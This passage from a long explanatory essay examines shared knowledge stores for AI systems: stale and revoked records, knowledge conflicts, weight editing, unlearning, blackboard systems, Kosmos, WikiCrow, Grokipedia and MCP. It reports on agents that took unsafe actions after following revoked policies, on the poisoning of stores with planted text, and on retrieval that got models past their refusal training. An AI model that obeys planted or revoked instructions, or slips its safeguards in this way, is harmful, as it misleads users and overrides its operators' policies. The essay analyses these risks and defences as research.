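If 14% of links named the wrong source, as in the test on Natural Questions, the chance that all five links leading to a conclusion named the right source would be 47%. At the 2.9% that Khan and Bhuyan measured on RAGTruth, the chance would be 86%. Both figures assume that errors are independent and that the planted phrases give a fair estimate of errors in ordinary use. The true error rate could be lower, because documents don't normally contain planted phrases, or higher, because the test cannot detect when a model answers from its weights and cites the right page.

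If engineers withdraw a faulty inspection report, a search for the conclusions that cite it will miss some that used it without citing it. The log of retrieved passages is more dependable, because a passage that the system never fetched could not have influenced the answer, except through the weights or through an earlier conclusion based on it. The engineers can recompute every conclusion for which the system fetched the report, and then every conclusion for which it fetched one of those conclusions. If the system fetches five passages for each conclusion and cites one, they will recompute about five times as many conclusions as they would by following citations, many of them unnecessarily.

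## Does correcting the store correct the system?

An edit to a shared store can fail to correct some of the services that rely on it, contrary to Drexler's claim that it corrects them all. After a clerk changes a bridge's load limit from 40 tonnes to 30, the software has to index the new notice, the search has to return it, and the reader model has to use it instead of the 40-tonne figure in its weights.

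Re-indexing one notice is routine. Most of the trouble comes from old records that stay in the store and from what the reader model learned in training.

### Old and new notices side by side

An authority has good reasons to keep a superseded notice. After an accident, for example, investigators will want to know which limit applied that day. But a similarity search may then return both notices, or only the old one. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), a developer asks how stable a function is in Node.js 15.14.0, and standard RAG returns passages about three versions, one of which marks the function as deprecated. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) points out that if the search finds only the superseded document, the system will report outdated information as fact.

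A system can also apply a new record too early. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) includes a small test on building regulations, run eighteen days before some amendments came into force. In each of the two indexes that held the amendments, the system presented a future provision as current in one case out of five. It answered correctly when asked whether a provision was in force, but otherwise it left out the starting date. In the same way, a system that drops the date from a notice reading "30 tonnes from Monday" could mislead a driver who asks on Sunday.

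Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems, which AI agents use to save facts for later sessions. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and had one of nine models choose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy allowed agents to send personal data to outside vendors and the new policy forbade it.

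Two systems returned the revoked policy, and both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. Graphiti did this with its default settings, and mem0 did it after the researchers switched off its filter for expired records. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The rate was 33.3% for GPT-5.5, and flagship models did no better as a group than cheaper ones. The store had marked the old policy as revoked, but the agent received only the text of the two policies and could not tell which was current.

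An instruction to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, for the same reason. A filter that removed revoked records before the agent read them lowered it to zero.

However, the filter works only if the store has recorded the revocation. When Shen and colleagues supplied the new policy as ordinary text and relied on the systems to detect the contradiction, three of the five recorded none of the nine revocations. Graphiti recorded four and Zep six, but Zep does not pass the revocation mark on to applications. So the clerk should mark the old notice as superseded as well as upload the new one.

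Software that looks for contradictions can help, but it needs information about which record is older. An early version of the researchers' guard inferred the records' age from the order of the search results. On one system it withheld the current policy, kept the revoked one, and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

Models can't reliably tell on their own when one source has replaced another. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), GPT-5 confirmed that one court decision had overruled another in 178 of 236 cases and wrongly denied it in 55.

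### The page against the model's memory

If the authority has deleted the old notice, the search returns only the new one, which gives 30 tonnes, while the model's weights still give 40. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. To describe how a model handles it, they need to know both how often the model follows a correct page when its own answer was wrong and how often it follows a wrong page when its own answer was right. A model could do perfectly on the second measure by ignoring every page, but then correcting a page would not change its answers.

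Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both rates on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They asked each model every question without help, then again with a page containing either the right answer or an altered one.

| Model | Follows a correct page against a wrong memory (%) | Follows a wrong page against a correct memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 31.3 |
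| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3 | 52.9 |

The models were more likely to accept a wrong page if they had low confidence in their own answer, and less likely if the error was large. When a page misstated a drug's maximum daily dose, which is 30 mg, GPT-4o accepted 45 mg but rejected 300 mg. A reader model might therefore catch a typing error that turns 30 tonnes into 300, but probably not one that turns it into 35.

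These models date from 2024, but they illustrate when a model's own judgement is worth having. Let w be the share of conflicts in which the page is right. Claude Opus would then answer correctly at a rate of

0.901 × w + 0.585 × (1 − w)

because it kept its correct answer against 58.5% of wrong pages. A model that always obeyed the page would be right at a rate of w. The two are equal when w is about 0.86. The road authority's records are probably right far more often than that when they contradict a language model, so plain obedience would serve drivers better. The open web may well fall below it on some subjects.

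#### Obedience in newer models

Several newer models almost always follow the text they are given, even when it is false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, most of them about who made a film or book, and put one false sentence before each question. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The last two columns come from a smaller run with 100 questions.

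| Model | False sentence alone (%) | After the model had given its own answer (%) | Told to use only the document (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

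The models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly unaided, so in many cases they had no correct answer to abandon. But in another run, each model was shown its earlier answer before the false sentence. GPT-5.5 switched in 98.3% of the cases where its earlier answer had been wrong and 98.2% of those where it had been right, so it was not switching on the basis of which answer was true. Jeripity Venkata showed the models only false sentences, so the experiment did not test genuine corrections, but a model that accepts false sentences this readily would presumably accept true ones too.

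The last two columns show that the operator can use one instruction to set how much a model relies on the store and how much on its own knowledge. Under "use only the document", every model would give the corrected load limit, but it would also repeat any mistake in the store. Under "use your own knowledge", GPT-5.5 would avoid most of those mistakes, but it would probably keep telling drivers that the limit is 40 tonnes. *Task Matters* (2025) also concludes that pushing models to rely more on the supplied text helps some tasks and harms others.

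#### How far the two rates move together

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) shows the trade-off, although it used experts' arguments instead of retrieved pages. After a model answered a question, the researchers gave it an expert's argument for a different answer. The correct answer was sometimes the model's and sometimes the expert's.

| Model | Switches to the correct answer (%) | Switches to an incorrect answer (%) |
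|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 15.6 |

All three models accepted good arguments a little less than twice as often as bad ones. Gemini accepted only about half as many errors as the other two, but also only about half as many corrections. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have been better at telling good arguments from bad ones. It switched to an incorrect answer in 5.0% of 221 cases and to the correct one in 22.2% of 27, though that is only six switches. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 5.6 percentage points more often when the same argument was attributed to an "expert" rather than an anonymous source. The sources that Drexler wants to attach to each entry could therefore make a wrong entry more persuasive as well as easier to trace.

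Models with better judgement can accept more corrections without also accepting more misleading passages. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge whether claims were true, first alone and then with evidence. Among claims on which the models had been consistent, DeepSeek-v3 accepted 41% of corrections and 28% of misleading passages, while Llama 3 with 8 billion weights accepted 31% and 70%. Larger versions of Llama 3 were better at telling corrections from misleading passages.

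The models also responded differently to corrections about recent events than to corrections that contradicted what they had learned. When the claims concerned events after its training, the small Llama model accepted 95% of corrections to its consistent answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 29%, compared with 44% on older matters. Whether a model accepts a new load limit may therefore depend on whether the notice seems to report a recent event or contradict something the model learned.

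Sun and colleagues then tried to automate the choice between the evidence and the model's own answer. Their method asks the model about a claim several times with the evidence and several times without, and follows the evidence unless the answers without it were clearly more consistent. On true-or-false claims, where guessing gets 50%, GPT-4o-mini using this method was right 67% of the time with correct evidence and 55% with misleading evidence.

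Resistance may be strongest on the facts that most need correcting. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' answers were hardest to change on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and load limits change.

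### Editing the store or editing the weights

An operator could instead try to correct the model itself, but publishing a correction does not change the model. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82–88% of cases, the models' output stated that the article had not been retracted.

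Weight editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Unlearning is meant to leave the model as it would have been if it had never trained on certain data.

| Method | Reach | Side effects | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the store | Every service whose search finds the entry | Few, though entries compete for places in the search results | Lasts until someone changes the entry, but old copies may survive elsewhere |
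| Edit the weights | Every use of that one model | Damage to the model builds up with repeated edits | Later edits tend to undo earlier ones |
| Unlearn | Every use of that one model | Often harms knowledge the developer wants to keep | Small changes to the weights can bring the knowledge back |

Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared store edits and weight edits on 506,035 questions. A program generated the questions from changes made to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. The researchers applied the changes in sequence to five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For the store edits, a RAG system kept the questions and answers in a store and fetched the two closest matches.

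RAG answered the original questions almost perfectly because it only had to find the stored question. It got 79% right when the researchers reworded the questions, and 66% when they rewrote them in the voice of characters such as a pirate or a detective. Three methods that change selected weights ruined the model within the first few hundred edits. WISE, a method designed for long series of edits, fell back to the accuracy of the unedited model within 10,000 edits. Ordinary further training did better than any of the specialised methods, especially when the researchers blended the new weights with the old after each round, but still much worse than RAG.

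RAG had weaknesses too. As the store grew, the system found older entries less reliably, and by the end answers took up to twice as long. It also hardly helped with questions that needed two edited facts. The search found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. A clerk who corrects the bridge's load limit can't assume that the route planner will work out which lorries now need another road.

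Answering from weights takes less computation than answering with retrieval because the prompts are shorter. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared storing the same facts in small models' weights and in a search index. Prompts were 75 tokens long without retrieval and between 90 and 827 with it. But a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 82% of questions from its weights alone, and one with 4 billion answered 90%, while both answered about 99% when given five retrieved passages.

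Some methods put new facts in a small added memory and leave the main weights unchanged. According to *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), these methods scale badly as facts accumulate and nobody removes the stale ones. A store that keeps old notices has much the same problem, but people can read it and delete them.

#### Why unlearning is hard to finish

The changes that make a model forget one thing fastest often make it worse at other things. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) found that this effect was strong when a model had to forget scattered training examples or facts about invented authors, and weak when it had to forget a whole category.

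A model may also stop giving an answer while keeping the knowledge behind it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods mostly change the part of the model that turns its internal representations into words, so the representations can still hold the information. *SoK* (2026), a review of the subject, likewise found that modest changes to the weights could restore information that unlearning had apparently removed.

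*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves a more basic limit for a developer who has the trained model and the data to forget, but no longer has the rest of the training data. Suppose a simple program learns the heaviest load that has safely crossed a bridge. It is given loads of 34, 36 and 38 tonnes and keeps only 38. If the 38-tonne record turns out to be false, the right answer becomes 36, but the program no longer has that number. To handle any possible deletion, it would have had to keep every record.

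A store keeps every record, so deletion from it can be exact. But the deleted fact may still be in the reader model's weights. The limited memory models avoid this for facts that training kept out of the weights.

### When the entry is wrong

Anyone who can write to a shared store can mislead every service that relies on it. Work on the safety of RAG has mostly dealt with this threat of someone planting harmful text where the system will search. A large store gives little protection, because the reader model receives only the few passages that the search returns. A handful of planted texts can therefore steer the answers to particular questions, even among millions of legitimate entries.

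In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), misleading material lowered average accuracy on medical questions from 71.1% to 38.0% across models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of Shen and colleagues' scenarios, the revoked record was an order to grant someone access, which resembles the text that attackers plant, and agents obeyed it in 115 of 180 trials.

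No defence in these studies solves the problem by itself:

- Checks on who wrote an entry can stop outsiders' text. They can't stop a mistake by an authorised clerk, or a policy that the organisation wrote and later revoked.
- A filter for revoked records misses planted text, because nobody has marked it as revoked.
- More passages per question can dilute a bad one. When Wu and colleagues added four documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed wrong pages less often, but their overall accuracy fell.
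- An instruction to check claims against the model's own knowledge might help, but Jeripity Venkata notes that its effect against deliberate attackers is untested. It would also make the model resist genuine corrections.
- An "evidence gate" in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* reduced switches to incorrect answers by 3.9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 6.3 for Claude Sonnet 4, with almost no effect on switches to correct ones. That is a real gain, but a small one.

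The strongest protection is probably to check changes before they enter the store. Unlike the open web, a shared store can have an operator who checks each change once for all the services that use it and requires a second person to approve changes to load limits.

### Safe passages, unsafe answers

Even a store with no planted text can make a system less safe. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested eleven language models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question once without retrieval and once with five paragraphs from the English Wikipedia, which the researchers had split into about 20 million. With retrieval, the researchers prompted the model to use only those paragraphs. Another language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

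Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the eleven, split by whether the retrieved passages were safe.

| Model | No retrieval (%) | Safe passages (%) | Unsafe passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
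| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe passages made unsafe answers much more likely, but only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of passages contained any. For the smaller Llama 3, 82% of the unsafe answers were given when the passages were safe. Sometimes the model used harmless information for harm, such as turning a text on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting it. At other times it ignored the instruction to use only the passages and added knowledge from its weights that it would have withheld without retrieval. A single retrieved passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more passages made unsafe answers more likely.

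An and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to refuse harmful questions in ordinary conversation, and that a request to summarise documents looked different enough to get past that training. They did not test this explanation directly. However, prompts designed to break the models' safeguards worked less well with retrieval. The models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may have had more safety training with documents in the prompt.

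Gemma gave few unsafe answers with retrieval because it was poor at using retrieved passages of any kind. It also refused 22% of a set of harmless questions answerable from Wikipedia, and it got only 43% of them right.

Apart from Gemma, the models that were safest without retrieval were mostly also the safest with it, so the choice of reader model matters a good deal. Editing the store would not have prevented most of the smaller Llama model's unsafe answers, because nothing was wrong with the passages. The developer would have to change how the model behaves when it reads them.

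## Do AI systems build up a store that others share, and who maintains it?

AI systems already write knowledge into stores that other AI systems use, but most of these stores serve a single job or organisation. Drexler expects something much broader, a large knowledge model that many systems would refine over the years. That would require machines to write entries worth keeping and someone to maintain those entries.

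### Programs around a blackboard

Programs were cooperating through a shared store by the 1970s, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a system that recognised connected speech. It had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) explains why one program could not easily do this alone. A listener who can't tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", must choose among four possible phrases using sounds, vocabulary and grammar together.

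Hearsay-II had separate programs for tasks such as classifying sounds, recognising words and parsing phrases. The programs worked through a shared database called the blackboard and did not call one another.

1. A program writes a hypothesis on the blackboard, for example that the word "tell" occurred in a certain stretch of the recording. The hypothesis has a credibility rating.
2. Every program has declared in advance which kinds of change interest it. A new word might trigger the program that parses phrases.
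3. That program checks whether it can contribute. If it can, it adds a hypothesis of its own or modifies one that is already there.
4. The system spends its limited computing time on the most promising of these actions first.

Hypotheses that fit together gain credibility. For instance, if the system assigns high confidence to one word being an adjective, it raises its confidence that the next is an adjective or a noun.

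Other researchers used the same structure to interpret images, dialogue and the crystal structures of proteins. But Hearsay-II reverses the arrangement Drexler wants. Its lasting knowledge of speech and grammar was inside the specialist programs, while the shared blackboard held guesses about what somebody had just said, which only needed to stay true until the system had interpreted the sentence.

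### Language models at the blackboard

Several groups have revived the blackboard design with language models as the specialists. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) replaces the separate memories that such agents usually have with one board that holds every message. In each of up to four rounds, a control unit reads the board and picks the agents to act next. Some are experts that the system creates for the question. Others have fixed roles, including a critic that points out errors, an agent that finds contradictions and a "cleaner" that deletes useless or redundant messages.

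The system averaged 81.7% on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 80.6% for the best rival group of agents in the main comparison. A single Qwen model that reasoned step by step scored 80.1%, so the board added little on average.

The effect also depended on the model. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the system scored 78.6% when every agent ran on Qwen, compared with 76.4% for Qwen alone. When every agent ran on the weaker Llama model, the system scored 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for Llama alone. Two models are too few to prove a rule, but the result is what one would expect if agents build on one another's mistakes as readily as their insights.

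*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a blackboard to find the right files in large, disorganised collections. The researchers divided each collection among several file agents. The main agent posts a request on the board without addressing it to anyone, and each file agent decides whether it can help. In one example, three of eight agents answered, and together they found every file needed to answer the question.

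The alternative is a controller that assigns each task to a particular agent, but it then needs information about what every agent holds. The table gives average scores on three sets of data-analysis questions.

| Language model | Search for the five closest files (%) | Controller assigns tasks (%) | Blackboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion weights | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
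| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0 | 27.6 | 31.4 |

The blackboard scored highest with every model, though even the best system failed most of the time. It also cost about 1.8 times as much per question as the controller. On astronomy questions, which came with 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than doubled, from 8.5% with a controller to 18.0% with the blackboard. Salemi and colleagues report this gain as 211%, but these scores give a gain of about 112%.

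Their file agents also keep notes from one question to the next. Before any question arrives, each agent inspects its files and works out how they are organised and how to process them. These notes are closer to the lasting, machine-written knowledge Drexler has in mind than anything on the board, but each agent uses only its own notes.

Blackboards are still in use for tasks with a clear end. *ARIADNE* (2026), for example, uses one to write programs for coding competitions.

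### Kosmos and its world model

Kosmos is a research system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. One type of agent writes and runs code to analyse the data, while another searches the scientific literature. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) attribute the system's ability to keep pursuing the objective for so long to a shared store, which they call a structured world model.

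1. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten analysis and literature tasks in parallel.
2. It writes summaries of the results into the world model.
3. It queries the world model to decide which tasks to run next.
4. When it judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Each statement cites either a paper or the file of code that produced the result.

An average Kosmos run writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers across 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that this work would take a human expert about 707 hours, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. At 174 working hours a month, that is 4.1 months. Scientists who worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate of about six months for the findings of a 20-cycle run. They also estimated that these findings would have taken them only about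 twice as long as those of a five-cycle run, so the returns seem to diminish as runs get longer.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues gave expert scientists 102 statements from three reports, without the code or papers behind them. The experts tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages and the total.

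| Type of statement | Accurate (%) | Accurate statements |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 85.5 | 47 of 55 |
| From the literature | 82.1 | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9 | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4 | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos recorded separate findings fairly well but combined them badly. The weakness in combining findings matters most for a shared store, because the world model is meant to let one agent's findings inform another's. The sample is small, however. With 11 correct out of 19, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%.

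In one run, Kosmos took an interpretation too far. It analysed the chemicals in the brains of mice whose body temperature had fallen, a state that protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. This conclusion closely matched an analysis by human scientists that Kosmos had not seen. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were also making new nucleotides. But the data showed the amounts present at one moment, not how fast the brains produced them, so they could not settle the question.

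Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos's poor interpretations probably come from confusing statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Errors in the underlying findings could explain just as much. At the measured rates, and with independent errors, an interpretation that rests on two statements from the literature and one from data analysis would have all three right 0.821 × 0.821 × 0.855 = 58% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the interpretations were right. Kosmos needs a better model or better training if its reasoning is at fault, but if the findings are wrong, someone should check them before they go into the world model.

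A Kosmos run produces three or four accounts of discoveries with about 25 claims in each, so a scientist would receive 75 to 100 claims and could expect 15 to 20 of them to be wrong. Each account rests on eight or nine agent tasks. If each task takes two hours to repeat, checking a whole run could take 48 to 72 hours. That is far less than the months Kosmos is supposed to save, but it is a lot of expert time, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no automatic method that can reliably check the claims.

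They also describe the world model as a way to manage one run. The scientist supplies the objective and data for each run, and separate runs on the same problem may reach different discoveries. A group that wanted a lasting store could save the accurate findings from every run, but it would first have to identify them.

### Articles that machines write

An encyclopedia is a more familiar kind of lasting store, and experts have compared machine-written articles with human ones. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems built by FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco: PaperQA2, an agent that answers scientific questions from the literature, and WikiCrow, which uses PaperQA2 to write articles about human genes. The models are old now, but the comparison is still one of the more careful of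 its kind.

PaperQA2 is a form of RAG that can search more than once. It turns a question into keywords, collects candidate papers and splits them into passages. A similarity search picks the 30 closest passages, and a language model summarises each one in light of the question and scores its relevance. PaperQA2 can also follow citations to and from the papers it has found. It then writes an answer from the best summaries, or declines to answer.

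On 248 multiple-choice questions about details in recent papers, 85.2% of the answers PaperQA2 gave were correct, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. These people had a week to work and were paid for correct answers. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions, and the shares of all questions answered correctly were about equal, at 66.0% for PaperQA2 and 67.7% for the people.

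WikiCrow queries PaperQA2 about a gene's structure, function, interactions and medical significance, and combines the answers into an article. Skarlinski and colleagues used it to generate 240 articles on genes that already had a full Wikipedia article. They drew 375 statements from the two sets of articles and had experts grade them without knowing which set each came from.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
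|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 1,219 | 890 |
| Statements that their citation supports (%) | 83.0 | 61.5 |
| Statements with no citation (%) | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Statements that their citation does not support (%) | 13.5 | 24.9 |

Skarlinski and colleagues then examined the unsupported statements by hand. The text contradicted its sources or went beyond them in 12 of WikiCrow's statements and 26 of Wikipedia's. Another 10 of WikiCrow's and 16 of Wikipedia's were probably sound but cited the wrong source or one that was too broad.

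This is good evidence that a machine can write reference articles that stay closer to their sources than volunteers' articles do. It does not show that 38.5% of Wikipedia's statements about genes are false, since a sentence without a citation may well be true. Gene pages probably have few readers who would notice a mistake, so WikiCrow might have less of an advantage on a subject with many active editors. The laboratory that built WikiCrow also ran the study.

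The articles cost $4.48 each and took about eight minutes to generate. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a first edition covering all of them would cost about $90,000, which would be cheap for a reference work. Keeping it current by regenerating every article once a month would cost more than $1 million a year at the same price. Regeneration would also erase any corrections experts had made by hand, unless the system had a way to preserve them.

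#### Looking for contradictions

Machines might also help maintain a store by finding the entries that need attention. Skarlinski and colleagues built a third system, ContraCrow, which extracts the claims from a paper and uses PaperQA2 to check whether anything in the literature contradicts them. It found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper across 93 biology papers. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of these findings.

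Agreement was lower when other experts judged whether the same passages contradicted each claim without seeing ContraCrow's reasoning. These experts agreed with one another on 75.5% of claims but with ContraCrow on only 60.4%. Some of the 70% was therefore probably due to the persuasiveness of ContraCrow's reasoning. This matters for any store in which people approve changes that a machine proposes, because reviewers who see the machine's argument first may be too easily convinced.

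A contradiction between two sources does not show which one is wrong, or whether either is. A 1985 paper reported that a certain protein occurs only in the fluid inside cells, and later work found it elsewhere too. The old claim was reasonable at the time, so a maintainer would want to add a date to it rather than delete it.

### Wikis without editors

By 2026 several research groups had built wikis that language models write and maintain for other language models. A model reads the source documents once, writes pages about the people, products or ideas in them, and links the pages. Agents then consult the wiki instead of searching the original documents every time.

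The system in *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) also updates its wiki with what its agents learn while they work. When the wiki can't answer a question, one agent searches the web and passes the results to another, which reads the existing page, merges in the new facts and overwrites it. In the paper's example, the search found six new facts about the software developer Peter Steinberger, including that he had joined OpenAI. The system answered the next question about him by reading the page once, without searching the web.

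The saving is real, and it is a small example of the accumulation Drexler hopes for. But a mistaken fact from the web would have entered the page in the same way, and later agents would have read it without seeing the search that produced it. Overwriting a page can also destroy the old version, which investigators might need after an accident, so the wiki needs a history of changes like the one Wikipedia keeps for every page.

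*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) deals with maintenance more directly. Its system keeps a file called the Error Book, which lists problems in pages written by language models, such as broken links, missing sections, unsupported facts and contradictions with other pages. For each problem, the system notes the probable cause and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. It adds all the open rules to the instructions for the next batch of pages. It also periodically rechecks the faulty pages and closes the entries whose errors no longer appear.

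This works much like a list of house rules for new editors. It suits faults that a program can recognise, such as broken links. Unsupported claims are harder to catch because the system relies on a language model to notice them, and that model may miss the same things as the one that wrote the page. The description lists the kinds of error but not how often they occur.

#### Measuring a wiki's errors

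One of these studies, *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026), tried to measure how well its wikis answered questions, but the measure had problems. It compared several ways to keep a wiki up to date with the news, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the scores on questions about particular events.

| What the answering model consulted | Average score |
|---|---|
| No wiki at all | 3.97 |
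| A wiki from the first 60 days, never updated | 3.83 |
| A wiki that pins the articles its method judges important | 3.71 |
| A wiki that pins every article and drops the oldest | 3.56 |
| A wiki that pins the articles known to be important | 3.45 |

The wiki with the best information came last, and the order is almost the reverse of what one would expect. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* attributes this to the judge, which rewarded fluent, confident answers and could not tell whether they were right because the events happened after its training. That explanation is plausible, and a reason to be wary of any AI-maintained store whose quality only another AI has graded. But the scores would look the same if the extra material had made the answers worse. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking the answers against what happened.

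#### Grokipedia

The largest public example is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. The version released in December had more than six million AI-generated articles, according to EDMO, a European organisation that monitors disinformation.

Much of Grokipedia began as a copy of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected nearly all of Grokipedia's articles within three days of its launch and found that 56% carried Wikipedia's licence and were basically derived from its text. These articles were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia originals, while the others were 77% similar to their counterparts. The articles without the licence were also 3.2 times as likely as their counterparts to cite a source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted.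 Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia did not cite it at all.

More references do not necessarily make such a work easier to check. At launch, Grokipedia's articles cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, but they were also much longer. Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds* summarises a later study of 17,790 pairs of articles, which found that Grokipedia had fewer references per 1,000 words. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that many Grokipedia articles in that study closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

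None of these studies measured how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. Tuquero (2025), a journalist at the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found errors and weak sources where Grokipedia's entries departed from Wikipedia, and EDMO reports similar findings from other research. A blind comparison like the one for WikiCrow could show how common such errors are.

Grokipedia shows that a machine-written store can be enormous and still depend heavily on work that people did elsewhere. If volunteers stopped updating Wikipedia, the articles Grokipedia copied from it would need another source of corrections.

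### Who shares what

A store is easiest to share and maintain within one organisation. Companies that index their contracts, manuals and support records can let many AI services search the same collection. The road authority's engineers would know who is responsible for each entry, and the route planner, the permit checker and the drivers' assistant could all use the store. However, another authority with a similar bridge could not learn from the inspection records unless the two authorities agreed to share them. Thousands of organisations may pay for much the same work and keep the results in separate stores.

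The web is the common store by default. AI systems from different developers read many of the same pages, and a correction on one page can reach all of them. Salemi and colleagues, for instance, gave their data-analysis system a search agent that reads three web pages per query and can search up to three times. The agent passes what it finds to its own system but doesn't add it to the web, so other systems can read the same pages but don't get its conclusions.

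#### A standard connection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, makes it easier to connect one assistant to many stores. Other large developers, including OpenAI and Google, adopted it in 2025.

1. The owner of a store runs a small program, called a server, in front of it.
2. The server sends a list of what it offers, such as "look up a bridge's load limit", with a description that a language model can read.
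3. When a driver asks about a bridge, the model chooses that lookup and fills in the name of the bridge.
4. The assistant's software sends the request to the server and gives the result to the model.

Without a standard, connecting 10 assistants to 20 stores could take 200 separate connectors, whereas a standard requires one implementation for each assistant and each store, or 30 in all. Drexler's 2019 report wanted a similar benefit from a common space of services, but here the model chooses from written descriptions instead of by the distance between embeddings.

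MCP standardises how systems request knowledge, but not the knowledge itself. Two road authorities could both offer a load-limit lookup, but one might use tonnes and the other US tons, or only one might include dates. The protocol does not check whether an entry is true or who is responsible for it. A server can also offer a way to add or change entries, so a system that connects to read the store may also be able to write to it.

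#### Wikidata and search by meaning

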